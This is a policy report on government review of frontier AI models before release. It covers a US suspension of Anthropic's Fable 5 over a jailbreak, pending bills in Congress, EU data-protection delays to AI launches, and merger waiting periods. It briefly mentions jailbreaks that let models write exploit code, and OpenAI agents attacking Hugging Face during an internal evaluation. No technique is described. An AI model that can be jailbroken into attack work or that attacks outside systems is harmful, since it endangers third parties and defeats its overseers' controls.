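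Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when an emergency order is justified. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

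### Losses to customers

The best-documented claim comes from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and whose developers include Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the US federal government, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that a company could not regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on the allegation.

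The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). None of these reports estimates the damage. In its commentary *Total Recall*, the analyst firm Forrester judged substantial harm to large businesses unlikely, because most had not yet built the models into their products. That is plausible given that the models had been on sale for three days, but it would be much less plausible after six months.

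Customers had no part in the negotiations and no warning of the order. Spencer Fane's lawyers noted that many contracts do not adequately cover an 18-day interruption, which is too long for the usual outage credits and may be too short to let the customer terminate.

### The case for and against the order

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends acting first and settling the technical merits later. If a jailbreak gave foreign attackers new abilities, every hour of access could do irreversible damage, whereas Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on. The company had itself described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had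 never raised the matter with the company.

The available law, rather than speed, explains why the order was so broad. Officials were worried about what the model could do in cyberattacks, but the law regulates who receives a technology. Under the letter's terms, a Canadian programmer with no interest in hacking lost access. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve American users, although an American criminal could do as much harm with a jailbroken model as a foreign one. A power designed for models could have let officials order Anthropic to block certain functions or restrict access to vetted users of any nationality.

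R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The objection is less convincing for a hosted model, since Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the order took effect in an evening. It would be strong if the weights were already public.

The lack of procedure is harder to defend. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that such assessments come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly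 of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve this discrepancy.

The missing evidence matters more because of Anthropic's history with the administration. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* reports that a federal judge found those measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. Anthropic and the government also had a security dispute unrelated to the Pentagon contract. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that were to receive Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials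 suspected of Chinese ties, and that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Without published reasons or a hearing, outsiders can't tell how much each dispute influenced the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

### Whether notice before launch would have helped

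We can only infer whether different rules would have changed the outcome. Requiring notice alone would probably have made little difference, because Anthropic says officials already had notice. The voluntary early access in Trump's order of 2 June did not help either, because agencies had not yet designed it.

A 30-day standstill might have done more if outside testers such as Amazon had received Fable 5 with its safeguards during that time. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of the public launch, which suggests that they would have found it in a month. Anthropic then had its new classifier ready in less than three weeks. The argument over how serious the fault was could have taken place before any customer depended on the model, and officials would have had to object by a known date. But Anthropic, government testers and outside groups had spent thousands of hours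 attacking the safeguards before launch, and a longer search by the same people might have missed the fault again.

A standstill would not have settled the dispute over foreign partners, and a hostile administration could have used it to hold the model back. A waiting period also would not remove the need for some power to act after launch, because people keep finding jailbreaks as long as a model is in use.

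## Bills in Congress that would make review before release compulsory

Several members of Congress want to replace the voluntary review window of June 2026 with a statute. The American AI Security Act comes closest to a standstill period. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November. It would require a developer to give its model to the National Security Agency (NSA) and wait up to 60 days before releasing it. Other bills would give officials early access to models but no power to block their release, or would let officials stop a model already in use. By early December Congress had passed none of these bills.

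### The American AI Security Act

According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Commerce Department would write the bill's regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the June order covers only cyber abilities.

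The evaluation would take 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead with the release if officials didn't finish the review in time.

The table below applies the bill to the earlier example of a developer that finishes an attack-writing model in March. Only the 30-day and 60-day limits come from the bill. The other dates and the terms are invented to show how the rule might work.

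| Date | The NSA finishes on time | The NSA misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March (day 0) | The NSA receives the model, the test results and the release plan | The same |
| 15 March (day 12) | Testers confirm that the attacks work | Testers are still busy with another company's model |
| 26 March (day 23) | The NSA proposes a filter on requests for attack code and three months of access for vetted security firms only. The developer offers one month | Testers confirm that the attacks work |
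| 2 April (day 30) | The NSA recommends the filter and six weeks of limited access | The government extends the review |
| 12 April (day 40) | The filter is ready, and the vetted firms get the model | Release remains forbidden |
| 2 May (day 60) | Limited access continues | The extension ends without recommendations |
| 3 May (day 61) | Limited access continues | The developer may release the model to everyone, without a filter |
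| 24 May (day 82) | The public gets the model, with the filter | The model has been public for three weeks |

In this example the developer benefits when the NSA is late, so a company that expects strict recommendations would have some reason to send incomplete test results and answer questions slowly. The Commerce Department's regulations could address this by pausing the deadline until missing documents arrive.

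NSA officials who were running out of time might be tempted to issue broad recommendations on day 59 to avoid losing control of the release. Because the recommendations are conditions of release, a developer that found them unworkable would have to carry them out anyway or keep the model off the market, unless the regulations gave it some way to contest them. In the table, the exchange of offers on 26 March happens only because the NSA chooses to negotiate.

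A lot would also depend on what counts as a substantial modification. Developers change hosted models often, and some changes are repairs, like the new classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5. If such a repair triggered a new review, customers could wait 30 days for a safety fix while still using the faulty version. The regulations would need to allow these repairs without the wait, preferably without letting developers avoid review by calling a more capable model an update.

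Gottheimer mainly argues that voluntary cooperation may not last. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he accepted that responsible developers had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but he didn't trust others to do the same. The events of the summer partly support him. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when officials asked, but a company with less to lose might have refused. He has also argued that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

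The NSA is a questionable choice as sole reviewer, even though it has the clearances and knows a lot about hacking, because part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems. A model that finds unknown flaws would be useful for that work, and the agency would have it weeks before the people who could repair the flaws. A second agency with a defensive mission, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could join the review to balance this. Gottheimer has separately called for CISA to get more staff and money to defend hospitals, water systems and power grids.

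### Early access and the power to refuse

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted a bill with a shorter wait and less government power over release. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would then share guidance on security threats, which the provider could ignore. After 21 days the provider could release the model whatever the testers had found, and even if they hadn't finished.

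Warner's bill uses a capability test that covers any model that performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would determine which capabilities meet this description. Including possible modifications makes sense for open-weight models, though a developer can't easily predict how others might modify its model. Providers could contest the need to enter a model in a public registry.

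The penalty for skipping the NSA is at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year. But the attorney general must first warn the provider and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A developer could apparently launch a hosted model without notice, sell it until the warning came, and withdraw it within the week without paying anything. This remedy would not work for an open-weight model, which cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. If a provider keeps selling its model, the fine runs until the NSA has issued its guidance on the model, and the bill sets no deadline for that guidance.

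The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would impose a much heavier fine of at least $1 million a day. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without taking part and supplying the materials the department requested, which could include the weights. A developer that had answered every request could release its model despite a bad test result. However, the bill sets no time limit for the testing, so officials could delay a launch indefinitely by continuing to ask for documents.

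An earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have let a new review office in the Commerce Department prohibit a model's deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Publishing a model's weights would have counted as deployment. The office, headed by an under secretary, would have had 90 days after accepting a developer's notice to review the model, and five more days to announce the result. A bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed the bill in December 2024, but it lapsed without becoming law.

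Romney's bill seems more generous than Gottheimer's to a developer whose release is prohibited. The office would have had to explain the prohibition, add technical feedback where appropriate, and complete a second review within another 90 days if the developer requested one. In effect, the two sides would have bargained in writing, with the developer changing the model or its safeguards in response to the office's objections. Two full rounds could have taken 190 days, or longer if the office was slow to accept the notice, and a competitor might well have released something more capable in that time.

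A Senate draft reported in September 2026 revives the idea of letting the federal government block models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would have access to new models for up to 30 days. The June order and the first stage of Gottheimer's bill use the same figure, but the 30 days would have a different effect in each case. If the reviewer cannot block a release, a developer that disagrees with the findings can launch on day 31, and the review then works mainly by giving officials and the public something to criticise.

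### Audits and orders to stop

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has attracted more support than any of the bills with a waiting period. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors by mid-November.

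The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, relies heavily on private auditors. It counts a developer as large if over three years the developer has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check compliance every year. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion also face assessments by independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

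A yearly audit may find that a company's safety procedures are poor, but the company could still release a dangerous model a week later. The developer's framework has to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, but the company still makes that decision. The Commerce Department may raise the act's thresholds by regulation but has no authority to lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it.

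According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk is imminent when it is "present or impending", so a risk that exists now would count even if the harm might be a year away. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend a model even if its auditors had approved it because they judged that its benefits outweighed its risks.

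Officials lacked a power like this in the Fable 5 dispute and used export controls instead. Because the power extends to internal use, it would also apply to models that a standstill tied to release would not cover. But the decision would remain with the same office that suspended Fable 5.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go through a federal judge to suspend a model, so officials would need evidence that could persuade someone outside the administration. Federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when a party shows immediate and irreparable harm, so delay isn't a decisive objection for a hosted model. Delay is a stronger objection if the evidence is classified or the developer is about to publish weights.

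Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with a Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

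Lieu's bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has earned nothing when it launches, so unless regulators treated it as part of an older product, the shutdown power would not apply at release or in the following months, when people are still discovering what the model can do. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. That could rule out a case like the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation.

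The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House, goes furthest. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. The pause resembles a standstill with no fixed length, and because it covers development, a company could not keep improving its model while it waited.

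### Who would have a say

| Bill | Reviewer | Time before release | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 | The developer must generally carry out the recommendations first. If the review is late, it may release the model |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | 21 days | Guidance only |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | No set time | None, if the developer has complied with the programme |
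| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (lapsed) | Review office in the Commerce Department | 90 days, plus 5 to announce the result | The office may prohibit release but must explain why |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors | Audits follow a yearly schedule | The auditor prescribes corrections. The Commerce Secretary may stop a model that poses an imminent risk |

None of the published bill texts in the table creates a duty to negotiate in good faith, and MeriTalk's account of Gottheimer's bill mentions none. Developers and officials would no doubt talk, as they did over GPT-5.6, but a developer could not complain to a court that the NSA had ignored its offer, nor could the NSA complain that a developer had entered talks with no intention of changing anything.

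The FRONTIER Act gives auditors a reason to bargain hard. A verification organisation can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe. It has a defence if it had already reported the fault and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. A cautious auditor will therefore put its objections in writing, which at least creates a record of what the developer refused to do.

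Affected parties such as hospitals and banks have almost no role in these bills, except in Warner's. His Senate bill requires the NSA to set up a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure can try a frontier model against their own systems before its public release. Companies that build or maintain those systems can use the test-bed too. Their access matters because few small hospitals employ anyone who could run such a test, but a supplier of hospital software could find and repair a flaw for hundreds of customers.

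They would have advance warning of the release and could test the system. Their findings would inform the NSA's guidance, but they would have no right to object to the release or ask for more time. Both they and the NSA would have to finish their work within the 21 days, and the bill reserves no part of that period for them. To turn the period into a negotiation window, Congress would have to let them propose conditions and require the developer to answer.

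### Supporters, critics and the rules for states

The FRONTIER Act's backers emphasise uniform rules. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor from California, praised the bill as a targeted set of national standards and an alternative to separate laws in fifty states. In comments carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, the US policy director of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic, as shown by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

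The dispute over state law matters for waiting periods because a state could adopt one before Congress does. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A state law that made developers wait 30 days doesn't obviously fall into any of those categories, but developers would surely argue in court that it did, especially if the state used the time to inspect test results. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws, so California or New York could still add its own standstill.

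### Prospects after the November elections

The elections of 3 November made legislation more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The main obstacle is still President Trump, who prefers voluntary commitments and can veto bills until January 2029. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and getting an ordinary bill past a filibuster would take four Republican senators.

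Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members of a House group that plans to write bipartisan AI safety bills. That is a respectable start for a law the president might accept, but far too few to override his veto.

The current bills have little time left, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs only 54 days before that date, so it is best understood as an early proposal for the next Congress. Lieu hopes to pass his shutdown bill before the session ends. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

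Democrats also disagree about what they want. Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would add audits and disclosure where AI systems help build their successors. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing. Members closer to Sanders want a ban. The bills fall under different committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one.

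Audits and incident reports look more likely to pass than a compulsory wait, because they already have bipartisan sponsors and companies can accept them without delaying a launch. A waiting period might have a better chance as part of a larger bill that the president would be reluctant to veto. Supporters of tighter chip export controls were trying this in November with the annual defence bill. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which writes a similar yearly bill for the intelligence agencies, and he has already drafted his NSA test-bed as an amendment to one of those laws. His 21-day period would be easier to attach than Gottheimer's 60-day one, partly because it would leave the final decision with the developer.

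## Data protection regulators and delayed AI launches in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, can already make a company wait before it launches an AI product. Since 2018, a company whose plans for people's data carry a high risk has had to consult a data protection authority first, and the authority has eight weeks to respond. Companies seldom use this procedure. The delays European users noticed, such as the extra month they waited for Google's Bard chatbot, resulted from informal talks or, in Italy, a ban.

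### The Article 36 procedure

The GDPR applies whenever a company collects, stores or uses information about identifiable people, including to train a model. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment covers the company's plan, why it needs the data, the risks, and its safeguards. If the safeguards reduce the risk enough, the company can start without telling the data protection authority.

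If a high risk remains, Article 36 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the company to consult the authority first. The company submits its impact assessment and describes its purposes and safeguards. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, perhaps because the company has overlooked risks or done too little about them, it must give written advice within eight weeks of receiving the request. It can take another six weeks over a complex case if it tells the company within the first month and gives reasons. It can also pause these deadlines while it waits for information it has requested.

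Suppose a company asks on 1 September to train a chatbot on its users' private messages. The authority must give its advice by 27 October, or by 8 December with the extension. If it then pauses the review for three weeks because a document is missing, the extended deadline moves to 29 December.

Neither side has a duty to bargain. The authority can do more than advise, though, because it keeps all its ordinary powers during the consultation, and these include ordering changes or forbidding the processing altogether. If it says nothing, the company may go ahead once the period ends, but it has no approval to rely on and the authority can still intervene later. (Article 36 never says in so many words that the company must sit out the whole period. A duty to consult "prior to processing" would mean little otherwise.)

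A company that skips a required consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for defying a ban is twice as much.

### Why companies seldom consult

Under the usual reading of Article 36, a company has to consult only if a high risk remains after it has considered realistic safeguards, according to Legiscope, a vendor of compliance tools. The literal text is broader and covers any plan that would be risky without safeguards.

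The company itself assesses how much risk remains. It can start the project if it rates that risk as moderate, but if it rates the risk as high, it has to postpone it and hand the file to an authority that can ban the project. The authority can dispute the assessment later, but only if it finds out about the project.

Reliable counts of these consultations are hard to find. The procedure doesn't seem to have come into use yet in the Netherlands. Ireland matters most for AI, because Google, Meta, X and many other technology companies have their European headquarters there, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission their lead regulator for the whole EU. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,222 "supervision engagements" with organisations of all kinds, up from 757 in the *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Of the 352 in 2025 that directly concerned multinational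 technology companies, the companies started 152 and the regulator 200. These figures cover contact in general, so they don't show how many Article 36 consultations took place. The regulator also advised on 77 draft laws and regulations in 2025, but government departments are the ones required to consult it on those.

Informal contact lets the company hear the regulator's objections early without having to declare that its product is dangerous, and it lets the regulator see documents it might otherwise never get. However, neither side has a deadline, and the regulator insists that such talks never amount to advance approval.

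Of the four best-known AI cases, only the Italian one began with a formal order.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | Legal lever | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | The EU launch | About a month | Requests for documents, with formal powers in reserve | Clearer information and more user controls |
| Meta, 2024–25 | Training on European users' posts | 11 months | A request that Meta accepted | Working objection forms, longer notice, data filters |
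| X's Grok, 2024 | Training on posts from a 12-week period | Permanently | An urgent application to the Irish High Court | Deletion of the datasets |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A service already in use | Four weeks | A temporary ban under the GDPR | A fuller privacy notice, an opt-out from training, an age check |

### Google Bard

Google released Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, in March 2023. By June it was available in 180 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom but no EU member state, as Brinkmann (2023) reported in *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again*. Google then told the Irish regulator it intended to launch in the EU that week. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, said his office had not had a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. The office asked for an assessment and answers to further questions "as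 a matter of urgency", The Decoder reported, and Google postponed the launch.

Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) quotes the regulator as saying that Google had made changes before the launch, especially to transparency and user controls. Users could find out how Google used their data and opt out of some uses. Europeans got the chatbot almost four months after Americans, but only the last month of that delay followed a public objection from the regulator. Before that objection, Google had kept Bard out of the EU without announcing a launch date.

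British users did not have to wait for Bard. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) wrote to Google on 15 June asking for any impact assessments of Bard and its underlying language model, PaLM 2. People in Britain had by then been using the chatbot for almost three months.

The month of talks in Dublin also left some issues unresolved. In September 2024 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2, partly to determine whether Google had carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR required for the model. By then Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* covers the inquiry.

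### Meta's eleven-month pause

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish regulator that it planned to train its language models on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. After the regulator raised concerns, Meta agreed to notify users directly and give them at least four weeks to object before training began.

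According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, people in some countries then couldn't open the objection form, nobody could use it in the mobile app, and some who filled it in got an error message or never learned the outcome. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to stop Meta's plan before it took effect on 26 June, according to an AFP story in SpaceDaily. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. It did the same for British users after a request from the UK regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

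Meta called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation", Silicon Republic reported. It argued that its models needed European posts to understand the region's languages and culture. The pause prevented Meta from launching its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Pauses European GenAI Development Over Privacy Concerns*.

Meta began training on European posts on 27 May 2025, eleven months after the original date. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta had changed by then. The objection form worked inside the apps and in every European country, and it had been available to users for over a year. Meta had notified all users again. It had also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output.

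Repairing a form took up very little of the eleven-month pause. The Irish regulator wanted all the European authorities to agree on how the GDPR applies to AI models, so in September 2024 it asked their joint board for an opinion. The board took the 14 weeks the law allowed and answered in December. Meta sent new documents in February 2025, and the regulator and its counterparts spent about three months reviewing them. A formal consultation under Article 36 would have ended after 14 weeks at most, unless the authority suspended the deadline, while the pause lasted 48 weeks. But a deadline might not have helped Meta much, since a regulator that was unsure of the law in September could have said no.

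The result was closer to Meta's original plan than to what noyb wanted. Meta still relies on legitimate interests, so it uses a person's public posts unless that person objects. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused four days before the training began. Meta brought a text-only version of its assistant, Meta AI, to the EU in March 2025, using a model it hadn't trained on European users' posts. The pause may well have delayed Meta AI, but Meta evidently could launch it without the European data.

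### Grok and the Irish High Court

X, formerly Twitter, gave the Irish regulator much more notice than Google had. In July 2023 it described its plans for a generative AI tool, and in December it sent an impact assessment for training future versions of its chatbot, Grok, on users' posts. In the documents, X identified safeguards that should be in place before training began, particularly clear information for users and a way to opt out.

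X started on 7 May 2024 without completing them. The regulator found out in July and asked X to stop, but X refused. On 8 August the regulator applied to the High Court in Dublin under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which allows a judge to suspend or prohibit the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. The regulator had never used this power before. X claimed that it might be unable to offer its platform to Europeans if the regulator won, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*.

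The threat of an order was enough to make X suspend its processing. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), dated the same day as the application, announced that X would stop using the public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), X later deleted the datasets and made its promise permanent on 4 September, when the court closed the case. Because X gave the promise to a court, breaking it could be contempt.

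This result was quick but narrow, since the promise covers only 12 weeks of posts and no judge ruled on whether the training was lawful. Deleting a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and the regulator's account of the settlement mentions no retraining. In April 2025 the regulator opened a broader inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok. The inquiry examines lawfulness, transparency and whether X may reuse posts for a new purpose, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

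Article 36 would probably not have prevented the breach. X had planned safeguards on paper, and a company doesn't have to consult the regulator if its planned safeguards reduce the risk. The regulator would have needed the power to check that the opt-out existed before any posts went into the training data.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and negotiated with the company only afterwards. It objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did nothing to keep children from using ChatGPT. A fault had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days before the order. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so the Garante had no lead regulator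 elsewhere to defer to.

OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day and refunded recent subscribers. The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do, most of it by the end of the month, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the service. Italian users now had to confirm their age. Europeans could fill in a form to refuse the use of their data in training, and OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used personal information. OpenAI still had until the end of May to submit a plan for a proper age check.

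Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, about as long as Google's delay, and led to similar concessions. But the ban took away a tool that Italians were already using and in some cases paying for. It also put more pressure on OpenAI than a postponed launch would have, because the service stayed off until the company satisfied the Garante. The Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do, which the American officials who suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 three years later never did for Anthropic.

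### What the delays changed

Most of the documented changes concern what companies tell people and how people can say no. When OpenAI told the Irish regulator about ChatGPT Agent, a feature that can book tables or compare flights on a user's behalf, the regulator asked for a technical demonstration of its guardrails. The changes that followed were to the help pages and the notices that new users see. LinkedIn made larger concessions before it began training models on members' data in November 2025. It cut the amount of data and the period it would draw on, strengthened measures to keep out under-18s' data, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. Riot Games, which wanted to record players' voice chat, said it would not train language models on European users' data in the first release.

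Europeans arguably waited months just for better notices, but a notice about training is much more useful before training than after it. A person who objects beforehand keeps their posts out of the model. A company can't easily remove them once training is over, so a broken objection form does lasting damage. This is a better argument for Meta's pause than for Bard's delay, since Google could have added most of its new user controls after launch.

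The list of improvements comes mainly from the Data Protection Commission, which has an interest in showing that its work is effective, and the companies might have made some of the changes anyway. It is also uncertain whether the safeguards work. The Commission expected Meta's own evaluation in October 2025, but in its annual report, published in June 2026, it described the evaluation as due once Meta has completed a training run with European data. The Commission also says that it has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's training or found it compliant.

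Early notice to regulators seems to shorten launch delays. Google gave the Irish regulator a few days' notice, and its launch was delayed by a month. OpenAI gave notice of ChatGPT Agent in February 2025 and launched it in the EU in July, the same month as in the United States, because the talks could take place while it was still building the product. LinkedIn gave almost eight months' notice and kept to its planned date. These are only a few cases and the products differ, but a rule that started the waiting period well before the planned launch would delay a company less than one that started it just before.

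### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR. It would keep the eight-week period but could change how often companies reach it. A common European list would replace the national lists of activities that require an impact assessment, and a second list would name activities that don't. Activities on the second list would in practice never come to consultation. The proposal would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, as Meta does, provided that people have an unconditional right to object. That would remove much of the legal uncertainty behind Meta's long pause.

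The EU has adopted a regulation on how its data protection authorities handle cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027. It sets time limits for formal investigations, normally 12 to 15 months, but informal talks before a launch will still have no deadline.

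## Waiting periods and negotiated remedies in merger control

Few companies use the GDPR's formal waiting period, but merging companies notified about 2,400 deals to the American and European authorities in the latest reporting year and had to wait by law before closing them. A merger between close rivals can raise prices or slow innovation, so officials check large deals in advance. Most pass within weeks. When a deal raises concerns, the companies usually offer to sell part of the business to another firm (a "divestiture") and bargain with officials over how much to sell and to whom. Neither the American nor the European system requires the two sides to negotiate in good faith. They negotiate because the companies want to close the deal and the authority would rather avoid a court case.

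The United States had no general waiting period for mergers until the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Before then, companies often closed harmful deals before officials could study them, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The government then had to sue, and even when it proved a merger was unlawful, the courts often refused to undo it.

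### The American procedure

In 2025 the act generally applied to deals worth more than $126.4 million. The buyer and the seller both file with the FTC and the Justice Department, which agree on which of them will investigate. The companies must then wait 30 days, or 15 for bankruptcy sales and cash offers to a company's shareholders. Under *15 USC 18a*, the period begins when the agencies receive the completed forms, or incomplete forms with a statement explaining the gaps.

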